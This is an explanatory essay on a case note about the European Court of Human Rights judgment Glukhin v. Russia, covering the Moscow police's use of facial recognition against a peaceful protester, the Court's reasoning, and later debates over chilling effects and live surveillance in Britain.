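# Francesca Palmiotto and Natalia Menéndez González on facial recognition, democracy and human rights

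## The article and the Moscow arrest it analyses

*Facial Recognition Technology, Democracy and Human Rights*, a short article by the legal scholars Francesca Palmiotto and Natalia Menéndez González, appeared in September 2023 in volume 50 of *Computer Law & Security Review*, a journal of technology law. It is a case note, which sets out a single court judgment and comments on it. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg delivered the judgment, *Glukhin v. Russia*, on 4 July 2023. The case concerned facial recognition, software that turns a face in an image into numbers and compares them with those of known faces. The Court accepted that the Moscow police had used it to identify, and later to find, a man who had protested alone on the underground. It held unanimously that Russia had violated his right to private life and his freedom of expression.

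Palmiotto and Menéndez González call the judgment a landmark for human rights and democracy because it was the Court's first ruling on whether facial recognition is compatible with human rights, and because the judges demanded a very strong justification for using it. They also call it "a clear-cut case", since Russian law offered no real safeguards and the police were pursuing an administrative offence rather than a crime. The Court therefore left open the hard questions of whether facial recognition is inherently incompatible with private life, which crimes would be serious enough to justify it, and when the police may treat pictures on social media as public. Palmiotto and Menéndez González expect later cases about terrorism and other serious crime, and are unsure where the Court would then draw the line.

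Palmiotto and Menéndez González qualify the word "first" in a footnote. In *Gaughran v. the United Kingdom* (2020), the Court had already dealt with police photographs that officers could search with facial recognition software, but in *Glukhin* it found for the first time that the police had actually used the software on the applicant. Monika Zalnieriute also counts *Glukhin* as the Court's first decision on the technology in her case note *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023). Both notes are early reactions. When Palmiotto and Menéndez González wrote, the judgment was not yet final (it became final on 4 October 2023), and the European Union was still negotiating its AI Act, so their remarks on that law concern the 2021 proposal.

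Palmiotto teaches criminal law and the law of AI at IE University in Spain. In her doctoral thesis, *Artificial intelligence and the transformation of criminal trials* (2023), she argued that AI-generated evidence moves the examination of evidence out of the courtroom and away from the parties, and that the law should guarantee the defence access to information and experts. Menéndez González, of CUNEF Universidad, works on facial recognition. For her thesis, *Cultured proportionality* (2025), she studied 48 opinions and decisions in which European data protection authorities assessed uses of the technology, and interviewed 25 current and former members of those authorities. She and Giuseppe Mobilio edited the book *Next Democratic Frontiers for Facial Recognition Technology*.

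The freely available text of the note is the accepted manuscript, which the journal had not yet copy-edited. The published version's account of the facts differs only in phrasing.

### The protest and the arrest

On 12 August 2019 Russian authorities arrested Konstantin Kotov, a political activist, and charged him with repeatedly breaking the rules on public events, a criminal offence in Russia. His case caused a public outcry. On 23 August Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of Kotov. The figure held a banner, written in Kotov's voice, objecting that he faced up to five years in prison for peaceful protests. The police did not interrupt the journey.

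Photographs and a video of it appeared on a public channel of Telegram, a messaging service. Who posted them is unknown, which matters to Palmiotto and Menéndez González because it bears on whether Glukhin had made the pictures public himself. The anti-extremism unit of the underground's police found the pictures while monitoring the internet, reported them on 24 August and took screenshots. On 26 August the unit reported that it had learned his name and home address through "operational-search activities", a Russian legal term for a range of investigative measures, but it did not name the measures. Nothing in the pictures identified him, and the Court noted that the police had needed less than two days to work out who he was.

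The main source for the arrest is Glukhin's own account. At about 10 a.m. on 30 August officers went to his home and did not find him. About an hour later they arrested him at an underground station and, he says, told him that the underground's facial recognition cameras had identified him. The Russian government neither confirmed nor expressly denied any use of facial recognition, and the Court inferred its use from the circumstances.

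The charge was minor. Russian law allowed one person to demonstrate without notifying anybody, unless the demonstrator used a "quickly (de)assembled object". On 23 September a Moscow district court decided that the cardboard figure was such an object, because it had a prop, and that Glukhin should therefore have notified the local authorities in advance. It fined him 20,000 roubles (about 283 euros), the highest fine for the offence. Glukhin appealed, arguing that the police had identified him unlawfully, because the law permitted operational-search activities only against crimes, and that the evidence was therefore inadmissible. He also argued that a fine for a peaceful protest violated his freedom of expression. The Moscow City Court rejected the appeal on 30 October. It held that the police had gathered the evidence lawfully under the Police Act, and that the peacefulness of the protest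 was irrelevant to a charge of failing to give notice. Glukhin applied to Strasbourg on 31 January 2020.

Palmiotto and Menéndez González's case note departs from the judgment on one detail. They write as if the police had identified Glukhin from the Telegram pictures together with recordings from two underground stations. The police had his name by 26 August and, according to the judgment, watched those recordings only on 27 August. On 2 September, when he had already been charged, they asked for footage from twenty-two more cameras at a third station. The identification therefore came from the Telegram pictures, as the Court described it. The district court relied on screenshots from the station footage, along with those from Telegram, as proof that the demonstration had taken place.

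### How facial recognition finds a person

Russian law did not require the police to keep any record of using facial recognition, so it is easier to follow how the technology works in British documents. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, describes the process in a 2026 briefing. The software detects a face in an image and converts its features into a set of numbers called a template. It then compares this template with those of known people and gives each comparison a similarity score. The system disregards any score below a threshold, which its operator sets between 0 and 1. Some British police systems use 0.6.

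The British government's guide *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) explains that lowering the threshold makes the system flag more of the people the police want, but also more people who merely resemble them. Raising it has the opposite effects. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory, an independent testing body, examined the live system of two British forces. At the settings those forces use, the system had an 89% chance of recognising a person on the list. The chance of falsely matching someone not on the list was at worst 1 in 6,000 when the list held 10,000 images.

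A score above the threshold means that two faces are alike but does not prove that they belong to the same person. In February 2024, a police system near London Bridge matched a community worker, Shaun Thompson, to a picture of his brother, who was on a police list. According to the press summary of the High Court of Justice's *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), officers stopped Thompson, asked him to prove his identity and threatened him with arrest when he refused to give fingerprints.

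Under the Council of Europe's 2021 guidelines on facial recognition, which the Court quoted in *Glukhin*, a picture of a face becomes biometric data only when somebody processes it by a technical means that allows unique identification. Anyone could look at the picture of Glukhin on Telegram, but the law gives stricter protection to the template that the police software would have made from it.

The police can use facial recognition in two ways. In retrospective facial recognition ("post-remote" in EU law), they search stored images for a match to a picture of an unknown person. A British officer might take a still from a security camera, a phone or social media and have a trained operator run it against the Police National Database, which holds over 16.5 million facial records. The system returns a list of the most similar faces, the operator decides whether any is a match, and an investigator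 checks the result against the other evidence. In Russia, according to a 2022 report by the human rights project OVD-Info that the Court quoted at length, the police search photographs from passports, other documents and social networks. They may therefore also be able to find people who have never been arrested.

In live facial recognition ("real-time" in EU law), police load faces they already have into a watchlist and point a camera at a public place. The software makes a template of each passing face and compares it with the watchlist. If a score reaches the threshold, officers nearby receive an alert, compare the two images and decide whether to approach the person. British forces have adopted a rule of deleting everyone else's biometric data at once, though the technology does not require this. For comparison, the Russian decree on transport security required underground stations in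 the highest security category to store their surveillance data for at least thirty days.

The Court inferred that the Moscow police identified Glukhin through a retrospective search of the Telegram pictures, then used live recognition to locate him on the underground on 30 August. Some accounts do not separate the two methods. The Federal Bar Association's article *Glukhin v. Russia*, for example, attributes the first identification to the live system as well. The Russian government told the Court that Glukhin's name was not on any list of wanted persons. But a live system can pick out only a face it has been given to look for, so if the Court's inference is right, his face must have been in the system in some form, whether or not the police called that a wanted list.

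### The rights at stake and the three questions

Glukhin relied on the European Convention on Human Rights ("the Convention"). Article 8 protects private and family life, the home and correspondence. Article 10 protects freedom of expression, which covers conduct and symbols as well as words, so Glukhin could invoke it for silently carrying a cardboard figure. Article 11 protects peaceful assembly. He complained under Articles 10 and 11 about his prosecution, and the Court examined that complaint under Article 10 alone, drawing on the principles it had developed for assemblies. Under Article 8, it examined the police's use of his facial data. He also complained under Article 6, the right to a fair trial, that the hearings had no prosecutor, but the Court saw no need to rule on that.

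A person can have a private life even on an underground train. The Court has long held that Article 8 applies in public places, though not to every glance or camera. Watching a street through a camera that records nothing does not by itself interfere with private life, but the authorities may interfere with it if they make a systematic or permanent record, particularly pictures of an identified person.

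These rights are not absolute. When the Court has found an interference, it asks three questions about it, and a state that fails on any one of them has violated the Convention:

1. Did the interference have a basis in law? The law must also have a certain quality: people must be able to find it and foresee how it will apply to them, and it must protect them against arbitrary use. Lawyers call this the "quality of law" requirement.
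2. Did it pursue a legitimate aim? Article 8 lists the permitted ones, among them national security, public safety and the prevention of disorder or crime. Article 10 has a list of its own.
3. Was it "necessary in a democratic society"? It must answer a "pressing social need" and be proportionate to its aim. A police measure can have a clear basis in law and a respectable purpose and still fail here, because it was too intrusive for the offence in question.

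Palmiotto and Menéndez González call the whole sequence a proportionality test, though strictly only the third question concerns proportionality. The distinction matters because a government can fix a failure on the first question by passing a better law, but it cannot justify a disproportionate measure through better drafting.

Russia was no longer bound by the Convention when the Court gave judgment. The Council of Europe, the organisation behind the Convention, had expelled Russia in March 2022, and Russia ceased to be a party to the Convention on 16 September of that year. The Court can still rule on events before that date, and all the events in Glukhin's case took place in 2019. The Russian government answered the complaint at first but stopped communicating with the Court in March 2022. The Court continued without it, as its rules allow.

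The Council of Europe, whose Court in Strasbourg applies the Convention, is separate from the European Union. The EU makes its own laws, including the AI Act, and its Court of Justice in Luxembourg interprets them. Every EU country is also a party to the Convention, so police in Paris must comply with both systems. Of the two, only the Convention has bound police in London since Britain left the EU, and in April 2026 the High Court of Justice tested the London police's policy on live facial recognition against Articles 8, 10 and 11. Russia was never in the EU. In *Glukhin* the Court quoted EU data protection rules and guidelines under a separate heading, as background, but it applied the Convention to the Moscow police. When Palmiotto and Menéndez González write that the judgment could shape the AI Act, they are predicting its influence on EU lawmakers, whom the Court has no power to instruct.

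## How the Court tested the police's use of facial recognition

### Proving a search that left no record

Glukhin's first difficulty was proving that the police had used facial recognition. No police document in his case mentioned it, and Russian law did not entitle him to see any record the police might have kept. The Court asked the Russian government directly whether the police had used it, and the government did not answer.

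The Court looked at the two alleged uses separately. On the retrospective search, it relied on the lack of any other explanation. The police had identified an unknown protester within two days without explaining how, and the Moscow courts had summarily dismissed Glukhin's attempt to challenge the police's methods. The Court also took account of OVD-Info's report that Russian police had used facial recognition software to identify many other protesters. It therefore held that it was "not unreasonable" for Glukhin to assume that they had used it on him.

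The evidence for the live search was Glukhin's account of what the officers told him and the government's defence. To show that the police had acted lawfully, the government cited the decree on transport security, which requires cameras that can detect and identify "target persons" on the underground. The Court treated this as an implicit acknowledgement that the police had used live facial recognition. This is the weaker of the two inferences, because the same decree covers the storage of ordinary footage and police access to it. The police certainly used ordinary footage in this case, so the government may have cited the decree for that reason alone. Palmiotto and Menéndez González point out that the police found Glukhin only about an hour after they had failed to find him at home, which the Court did not mention at this stage of its reasoning. The timing is consistent with a live alert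 but does not prove that there was one.

Palmiotto and Menéndez González call this easing of the burden of proof "an important achievement". Police are secretive by habit and often by law, and if they keep no record of a search, a person who must prove it with documents will always lose. After *Glukhin*, a government cannot count on defeating a complaint by keeping no records and staying silent.

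How far the easing goes is less certain. Palmiotto and Menéndez González attribute the words "reasonably assumed" to the Court, but its own wording was more guarded, and it accepted Glukhin's account only "in the particular circumstances of the case". One of those circumstances was that the government gave no explanation. If a government in a later case replied that an officer had recognised the applicant, or that an informant had named him, the applicant would have a much harder time.

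Once it had accepted that the police used facial recognition, the Court readily found an interference with private life, because two earlier British cases supported that finding. In *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008), the police had kept the fingerprints, cell samples and DNA profiles of two people who had not been convicted. The Court held that storing data about someone's private life interferes with it, whatever the police do with the data afterwards. *Gaughran v. the United Kingdom* (2020) concerned a man convicted of drink-driving in Northern Ireland, whose photograph the police meant to keep indefinitely. The Court held that storing a photograph that officers could search with facial recognition was an interference, and in *Glukhin* the police had actually run the search.

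The Court cited *Gaughran* for the point that storing such photographs, combined with the police's ability to search them, is an interference with Article 8 rights, which a state may still be able to justify. Palmiotto and Menéndez González go further in a footnote, writing that the British police's ability to search the photographs violated Article 8. But Britain lost that case because its police kept the data indefinitely, regardless of how serious the offence was, and gave people no real chance of having the decision reviewed.

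### The rules missing from Russian law

The Russian government named four legal bases for what the police had done. The Court rejected one of them, the Operational-Search Activities Act, because it covers only crimes. Russia's own Constitutional Court had ruled in 1998 that officers must stop such activities as soon as an offence turns out not to be criminal. Glukhin had made this argument in Moscow and lost. The other three, the Code of Administrative Offences, the Police Act and the transport decree, together allowed the police to collect evidence of minor offences and gave them access to the underground's cameras. The Court accepted this as a basis in law.

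Whether the law was good enough was another matter. The Court laid down that a state using facial recognition must have detailed rules on its scope and application, with strong safeguards against abuse, and that live use makes the safeguards more necessary still. Russian law allowed the processing of biometric data "in connection with the administration of justice". On its face that phrase covers any court case about anything, and the government could not point to a single Russian ruling that read it more narrowly. The Court found no limits in Russian law on:

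- the situations in which the police may use facial recognition
- the purposes for which they may use it
- the categories of people they may target
- the processing of sensitive personal data

Nor had the government pointed to any of these procedural safeguards:

- a procedure for authorising the use of facial recognition
- procedures for examining, using and storing the data
- supervision of the police
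- remedies for the people affected

Palmiotto and Menéndez González infer from these gaps in Russian law what any national law must contain. The Court was describing only Russian law, but it had just called detailed rules and strong safeguards "essential", so their reading is fair.

Palmiotto and Menéndez González go too far, however, when they say the Court concluded that Russian law did not meet the quality of law requirement. The Court wrote that it had "strong doubts" on the point but moved on without settling it. They also overstate the Court's view on the freedom of expression complaint. The Court saw "reason to doubt" that anyone could have foreseen how the rule on "quickly (de)assembled" objects would apply to a cardboard figure, but they report a finding that the rule was not foreseeable enough.

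The Court could leave the point open because it did not take the questions of lawfulness, aim and necessity in the usual order. It treated them as interlinked, as Dzehtsiarou (2024) remarks in *Human rights limitations to face recognition technology*, and explained that it could not separate them in this case. It cited *S. and Marper* for this method. In that judgment, too, it had declined to decide whether a vaguely worded British statute met the quality of law requirement, and had found a violation because keeping the data was disproportionate.

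Because the Court rested the violation on necessity, other governments with similar laws could not justify this use of the technology by adding a list of offences, an authorisation procedure and a supervisor. In *Glukhin v. Russia*, an analysis for the blog Strasbourg Observers, Cristina Cocito (2024) reads the judgment as forbidding the blanket use of facial recognition to identify protesters unless detailed rules and adequate safeguards are in place. That condition fits the Court's passage on the quality of law but fits poorly with the outcome. Even if the Moscow police had fully complied with an exemplary statute, they would have had no pressing need to track down a man for failing to give notice of a peaceful protest.

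The Court did not fully separate the two grounds. It reached its conclusion "in the light of all the above considerations", which included its doubts about the law. While discussing necessity, it again criticised Russian law for permitting the processing of biometric data in the investigation of any offence, however trivial. Palmiotto and Menéndez González are therefore right that the poor quality of the law counted against Russia. But the Court expressed doubts about the law without ruling that it failed the test, so a lawyer who cited *Glukhin* as a case in which a vague law failed would be overstating the judgment. When the Court condemns a measure on both grounds, it says so plainly. In *Selishcheva and Others v. Russia* (2025), which concerned political data that the authorities had collected and shared with election officials, it held that the interference was neither in accordance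 with the law nor necessary in a democratic society.

### Why the search was not necessary

The Court answered the second of its three questions, whether the police had a legitimate aim, in one sentence. It assumed that they were trying to prevent crime, although Glukhin's offence was not a crime in Russian law and he denied that they had any legitimate aim. Palmiotto and Menéndez González regret that the Court did not define "public interest" and "national security", which governments have invoked to justify unlawful uses of facial recognition. The Court did not need to define either term because it had assumed a different aim in Russia's favour.

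To assess necessity, the Court first considered how intrusive the police's measures were. It called both uses of facial recognition "particularly intrusive", especially the live one. It required stronger justification for more intrusive measures, and "the highest level of justification" for live facial recognition. The content of the data made the intrusion more serious, because pictures of a man at a protest reveal his political opinions, a type of sensitive data that the Convention protects more strictly.

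Palmiotto and Menéndez González see this high benchmark as "a clear message for policymakers". They add in their conclusion that facial recognition as such requires a "heightened level of protection" in national law. The Court used that phrase more narrowly, for sensitive data such as political opinions. The difference would matter if the police used facial recognition on a suspected burglar. They would still need a strong justification, but his picture need not reveal anything about his politics, so they could not be accused of processing his political opinions.

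The Court then weighed the intrusion against the offence. Glukhin had held a solo demonstration without giving notice. Nobody had accused him of blocking traffic, damaging property, using violence, or endangering public order or transport safety. The Court also observed that using the technology to identify and arrest peaceful protesters could have a chilling effect on free expression and assembly. It held that identifying Glukhin from the Telegram pictures did not meet a "pressing social need", and that using live recognition to find and arrest him did so even less.

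The Court did not have to define the "highest level of justification" required for a live search, because Russia's reasons were too weak to meet even the lower level required for a retrospective one. It also did not ask whether officers could have identified Glukhin by ordinary means, such as questioning people who knew Kotov. Palmiotto and Menéndez González think a proportionality test should ask whether less intrusive methods were available. The answer would not have changed the outcome in Glukhin's case, since the Court saw no pressing need for the police to use facial recognition on him.

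The Court had already decided that the prosecution violated Article 10, and it relied on that finding here. Even if the arrest and the fine had a proper legal basis, they were not necessary. The protest was peaceful and disrupted nothing, and the Russian courts had considered only "the need to punish unlawful conduct". They had not asked whether a man carrying a cardboard figure with a banner was expressing an opinion.

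The best-known sentence of the judgment combines the two rights. The Court concluded that the use of highly intrusive facial recognition "in the context of the applicant exercising his Convention right to freedom of expression" was "incompatible with the ideals and values of a democratic society". Palmiotto and Menéndez González quote this sentence in full, but they leave out the phrase about freedom of expression when they summarise the judgment in their opening paragraph and conclusion. The omission makes it seem that the Court declared the technology itself incompatible with democracy, when it condemned the police's use of it against a man who was exercising his freedom of expression.

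Glukhin asked for 15,000 euros for non-financial harm, and the Court awarded him 9,800. It also awarded the full 6,400 euros he claimed for legal costs.

### What the Court left undecided

The Court considered only whether the police had been justified in processing Glukhin's data. It explicitly left open whether facial recognition "may in general be regarded as justified under the Convention". It was again following *S. and Marper*, in which it had ruled only on the data of people without convictions, not on DNA databases in general.

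Palmiotto and Menéndez González find that the judgment "seems to swing between different positions". The Court accepted that the fight against crime, especially terrorism and organised crime, depends heavily on modern identification techniques, but it also used very strong language about live recognition and democratic values. Much of this swing disappears once the missing phrase is restored, because the Court directed its strongest words at the use of facial recognition against a peaceful protester and its milder ones at the investigation of crime. Its scale of justification also points away from a total ban, since it would make little sense to demand the highest level of justification for something that could never be justified. But that is an inference, and the Court could still decide in a later case that some form of live recognition can never be justified.

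Palmiotto and Menéndez González also complain that neither the Court nor the Russian law it described gives details of the facial recognition database, such as who may use it and how long it keeps the pictures. They add that the Court did not discuss what would happen to Glukhin's images. They concede that this may not be a court's job, but fear that without concrete rules, security will be left to the industry and become "just another box to tick".

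Their complaint is largely justified, although the judgment contains somewhat more than they suggest. The Court said that a law must provide minimum safeguards on points including how long data are stored, third parties' access to them and their destruction. It also recorded that the police, the Federal Security Service and the transport regulator all had access to data from the underground's security systems, and it mentioned a minimum storage period of thirty days but no maximum. But these rules concern camera footage. The Court did not explain who controlled the collection of known faces with which the police compared Glukhin's, or how his face came to be in it. It ordered Russia to pay him but not to delete anything. The Court had to examine retention closely in the two British cases because the applicants had complained that the police were keeping their data, whereas Glukhin complained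 mainly about how the police had used his.

### Unlawful searches and fair trials

One question that Palmiotto and Menéndez González list as unanswered is whether a trial can still be fair if the police identified the suspect in breach of Article 8. They explain that the Court did not reach this question because Glukhin had raised it in Moscow but not in Strasbourg, where his only complaint under Article 6 was the lack of a prosecutor.

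The Court's earlier case law would not have helped him much. The Court leaves the rules of evidence to national law and asks whether the proceedings as a whole were fair. It considers whether the defendant had a real opportunity to challenge the evidence and oppose its use, whether the evidence was reliable, and whether other evidence supported it. A breach of Article 8 does not by itself make a trial unfair. In *Khan v. the United Kingdom* (2000), the police had secretly recorded a man with a listening device when no statute regulated such devices, and the recording was in effect the only evidence against him. The Court found a violation of Article 8 but not of Article 6, because he had been able to contest the recording before the British courts, which could have excluded it.

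The Court is stricter when the police obtain evidence by ill-treatment, which Article 3 of the Convention forbids absolutely. Palmiotto and Menéndez González cite the leading case, *Gäfgen v. Germany* (2010), in which a Frankfurt police officer threatened to hurt Gäfgen, a kidnapper, unless he revealed where he was holding a boy, who was in fact already dead. A trial is automatically unfair if the trial court uses a confession obtained in this way. Physical evidence found through inhuman treatment short of torture makes a trial unfair only if it affected the verdict or the sentence. The Court held that Gäfgen's trial had been fair because he had confessed again in court and the German judges had based the conviction on that confession. Since even evidence found by threatening a suspect does not always make a trial unfair, evidence from an unlawful face search is unlikely to do so automatically.

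Palmiotto and Menéndez González wonder whether the Court will "take a step further" now that software generates so much evidence. They refer to Palmiotto's doctoral thesis, in which she argues that the law should guarantee the defence access to information and experts. Her argument applies most directly when the prosecution relies on the software's output to prove its case. If the only evidence that the defendant was at the scene is a similarity score, a defence lawyer can hardly challenge it without knowing which system produced the score, what threshold the operator set or how often the system is wrong. The test that the Court applied in *Khan* could accommodate this argument, since it already takes account of reliability and of the defendant's chance to respond.

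*Glukhin* would have been a poor case for challenging facial recognition evidence under Article 6. Palmiotto and Menéndez González write that the Russian courts relied on evidence provided by facial recognition, but according to the Court, the district court relied on screenshots. The police had taken the ones from Telegram before they knew who Glukhin was. The facial recognition search gave them his name, but the screenshots were enough to prove the protest without the software. Glukhin's recorded arguments concerned the cardboard figure, the powers of the police and his freedom of expression, not whether he was the man in the pictures. His best point under Article 6 would have been that the Moscow courts dismissed his objection to the search without examining how the police had carried it out.

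### Later rulings

The Court has since applied *Glukhin* at least once. In *Galkin and Others v. Russia* (2024), a committee of three judges considered eighteen applications from people whom the Russian authorities had punished over public protests. One of them, Yuliya Sheveleva, was fined 15,000 roubles for taking part in a rally for the opposition politician Alexei Navalny in Yekaterinburg in January 2021, after the police identified her by facial recognition. The committee found a violation of Article 8 in her case and awarded her 5,000 euros. Three applicants whose only additional complaint was the lack of a prosecutor received 3,500 euros each.

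The committee added no reasoning of its own on facial recognition and cited *Glukhin* as "well-established case-law" less than a year after that judgment. Its ruling still extends the precedent a little. Sheveleva had joined a rally rather than protesting alone, and the summary of her complaint mentions only that the police identified her, not that they tracked her with live cameras. This supports the view that a retrospective search for a peaceful protester can violate Article 8 on its own.

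The tables at the end of similar judgments may contain other findings like this one. The Court delivered 156 judgments on Russia in 2025 alone, covering 1,822 applications (European Court of Human Rights, 2026). In 2020, the activist Alyona Popova and the politician Vladimir Milov brought a broader challenge, complaining to the Court about the use of facial recognition at an authorised Moscow rally that at least 20,000 people had attended (Human Rights Watch, *Moscow's Use of Facial Recognition Technology Challenged*, 2020). Their lawyer described it as the first case in Strasbourg to challenge the technology as a means of mass surveillance. As of December 2026, the Court does not appear to have ruled on it, or on a case in which the police used facial recognition against serious crime.

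## Effects on protest and on everyone who passes a camera

Palmiotto and Menéndez González make two arguments about democracy that apply beyond Glukhin's case. First, people may stop protesting if the police use facial recognition on protesters. Second, live facial recognition scans everyone who passes a camera, so a law about whom the police may look for cannot protect everybody else. The Court accepted that protesters might be deterred but did not rule on the scanning of passers-by.

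### Protesters who stay away

A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful activity, such as protest, because they fear being identified or punished. In *Glukhin* the European Court of Human Rights wrote only that using facial recognition against peaceful protesters "could have a chilling effect". Palmiotto and Menéndez González report the Court as saying that the technology "has chilling effects on other human rights". They state a possibility as a fact and omit the reference to peaceful protesters. They are closer to the judgment when they argue that lawmakers should consider a system's purposes as well as its design. They also cite Xinjiang, where the Chinese authorities have used facial recognition to watch and oppress Uyghurs.

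The Court did not need to measure the effect on protest, because it could find a violation on the ground that the offence was trivial. It had two general statements about the effect. The UN High Commissioner for Human Rights explained, in a 2020 report that the Court quoted, that protesters used to have some protection in a crowd against being singled out. Facial recognition weakens that protection because the police can identify many or all of them automatically, and many people feel discouraged from demonstrating if they fear the consequences. Article 19, a free-expression organisation that intervened in the case, argued that people who know they are being watched may not protest.

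*How the Russian state uses cameras against protesters* (2022), the OVD-Info report that the Court quoted, describes how police detain people after a protest has ended. In 2018 OVD-Info counted 219 such cases in 39 regions, usually involving one or two people per event. The police began to do this widely in 2020, and OVD-Info attributes the increase to facial recognition and the monitoring of social networks. Officers took people from workplaces, university classes and, in one case, a school lesson. Russia had also extended the time limit for prosecuting the most common protest offence to a year, so police could detain a protester months later. Several such offences could lead to a criminal charge of the kind Kotov faced. OVD-Info concluded that these delayed arrests intimidate potential protesters.

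The numbers had grown by August 2023, when OVD-Info knew of at least 595 cases in which the authorities had used facial recognition against dissenters. It classed 141 of the detentions as "preventive". Reuters reviewed more than 2,000 Moscow court cases for *Court cases that used Russian surveillance as evidence* and found that cameras had played an important role in the arrests of hundreds of protesters. Most of the cases that relied on surveillance involved ordinary footage from the city's cameras, but several files contained references to a facial recognition algorithm.

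These figures measure how often the police caught protesters, not how many other people stayed at home. To measure deterrence, a researcher would have to compare turnout, or willingness to protest, with and without facial recognition while other risks stayed the same. That is especially hard in Russia, where protesters also risk fines, detention and, after repeated offences, prison. Preventive detention also keeps people away from protests by force, whether or not the cameras frightened them.

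Silkie Carlo, a claimant in the High Court case *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (2026), testified that live facial recognition in London had deterred her from attending public events. She is the director of Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against the technology. She belonged to a republican group that organised a demonstration at the King's Coronation, but when the police announced that they would use live facial recognition there, she decided not to go. She avoids the Notting Hill Carnival for the same reason. Her account shows that people can be deterred without any threat of a Russian-style prosecution. But she is one person, and a committed opponent of the cameras, so her reaction may not be typical.

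In his chapter of Menéndez González and Mobilio (2025), *Next Democratic Frontiers for Facial Recognition Technology (FRT)*, Giuseppe Mobilio presents *Glukhin* as an example of how identifying people in public can discourage them from taking part in politics. He also describes how facial recognition could make voting easier by letting people prove their identity from home. His chapter supports the view that the purpose of using facial recognition matters, but he does not measure how many people the cameras deter.

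Facial recognition therefore plausibly deters protest, and some people do stay away, but we cannot tell from this evidence how many. The fear also doesn't depend on live cameras. According to OVD-Info, the police also identified protesters from Telegram channels, YouTube and personal social media pages. Police could still use a stranger's phone video to identify a protester who avoided all their cameras, so a ban on live recognition alone would leave much of the risk in place.

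### Why a watchlist rule does not protect passers-by

Palmiotto and Menéndez González also question one of the safeguards that the Court found missing from Russian law, a limit on the categories of people whom the police may target. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Live facial recognition works only if cameras constantly film the people in an area.
2. The software must process every face it detects in order to find the few that the police want.
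3. A rule about whom the police may look for therefore does not limit whom they scan.
4. Such a rule may work for a retrospective search, but it cannot contain live recognition.

Palmiotto and Menéndez González write that nobody can "delimit the bull's eye" of a technology that "indiscriminately targets everyone". They say the police used to suspect a particular person first, then gather evidence to confirm or dispel the suspicion. With live recognition, they write, "every citizen is a suspect by default", and the police can learn where people go, with whom and when.

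Their example is Moscow, which, according to the Court, had fitted more than 3,000 cameras with live facial recognition by September 2017 and brought the technology to the underground in spring 2018. By September 2020 the city had equipped all of its roughly 175,000 cameras, and by 2022 it had more than 220,000. The mayor said that a live system was tested in 2019, the year of Glukhin's arrest, so the police may have caught him with a system that was still being tested.

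Palmiotto and Menéndez González call mass surveillance the "elephant in the room that the Court did not see", but the Court had quoted two documents that describe it. The UN report warns that using facial recognition at an assembly interferes with privacy "on a mass and indiscriminate scale". The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, had written that remote biometric identification in public has no place in a democratic society because it inherently entails mass surveillance. The Court adopted neither statement. It more likely left the issue aside because Glukhin was the man the police were looking for, and he complained about what they had done to him. A complaint about mass surveillance would have had to come from a passer-by whom nobody was looking for.

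The argument is right that even a perfect watchlist rule leaves every passing face to be scanned. But "target" can mean everyone whose face the police process or only the people they are looking for. Someone who walks past is checked, as a driver is by a number-plate camera, and need not be under any suspicion. Whether the police can also reconstruct that person's movements depends on what they keep. The Moscow police might well be able to, because they could search stored footage and passport photographs. A system that immediately deletes every unmatched template would not allow this. Rules on places, times and deletion can therefore limit live recognition in ways that a rule on who may be on the watchlist cannot.

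The contrast with retrospective searches is also less sharp than Palmiotto and Menéndez González suggest. If the police run a retrospective search against a database of passport photographs, the search covers almost every adult. The law would have to limit who is in the database as well as whose picture the police may submit. In their introduction to the 2025 book, Menéndez González and Mobilio put the contrast more cautiously, writing that live recognition is "traditionally" considered more dangerous because it allows mass surveillance, and that retrospective recognition is "usually" aimed at particular people.

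In a related objection, Cocito's 2024 analysis notes that the Court wanted laws to specify the type of data the police collect, but did not consider that live recognition targets everyone equally. She also criticises the Court for not examining more closely how the different kinds of facial recognition affect privacy. Unlike Palmiotto and Menéndez González, she suggests that the Court's silence may count against banning live recognition on fundamental rights grounds. That is a lot to infer from a judgment in which the Court expressly declined to rule on the technology in general.

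### The English reply: negligible for each person

English judges have ruled on the passer-by's complaint. In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), which the High Court summarised in its 2026 judgment, the claimant was not on a watchlist and the police had not stopped him. In 2019 the High Court had held that live recognition interferes with the private life of everyone it scans, even if the police discard the data almost immediately, but that the South Wales police had acted lawfully. The Court of Appeal disagreed about the lawfulness, because the force's rules did not make clear who could be put on a watchlist or set criteria for where officers could use the cameras. One watchlist category, "other persons where intelligence is required", could cover almost anyone.

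But the Court of Appeal also held that the interference was proportionate. It considered the effect on the claimant negligible, and held that weighing this effect called for judgment rather than multiplication, so it carried no more weight because many other people had experienced it too. This is the strongest reply to Palmiotto and Menéndez González. On this view, if scanning one passer-by does almost no harm, scanning a million does not violate anyone's rights.

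The reply works better for privacy than for democracy. A claim under Article 8 concerns a person's own private life, so it makes sense to ask how much that person has lost. The loss of anonymity in public places is a different kind of harm. One scan hardly reduces that anonymity, but a city where people expect to be scanned everywhere may have fewer protests. The Court of Appeal's reasoning also depends on deleting the data, which it called "crucial", so it does not apply to a system that keeps the data.

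### The London police's policy

After *Bridges*, a police force needed clear rules on whom it could look for with live facial recognition and where it could use it. The Metropolitan Police, London's main force, adopted its current policy on 11 September 2024. Carlo and Shaun Thompson, the community worker whom officers had stopped near London Bridge, challenged the policy. The High Court describes it as permitting live facial recognition in only three situations.

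| Permitted use | Where | Who may be on the watchlist |
|---|---|---|
| Hotspots | Small areas in the top quarter of their police district for crime or for growth in crime, areas where missing people are likely to be, and nearby access routes | Suspects in the kinds of crime common there or in serious crime, people wanted by the courts, people under certain court orders, some supervised offenders; missing people in the areas chosen for finding them |
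| Security operations | In or near critical infrastructure, or public events where intelligence indicates a threat | People with terrorism convictions, suspects in serious crime or offences that threaten public safety, people wanted by the courts, and several narrower groups |
| Specific intelligence | A place where a particular eligible person is likely to be | Suspects in serious crime, people wanted by the courts, some supervised offenders, missing or vulnerable people, and some victims of serious crime |

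The system must immediately and automatically delete the template of anyone who does not match, and it blurs that person's face on the officers' screens. The police must delete the watchlist within 24 hours but may keep the camera footage for up to 31 days.

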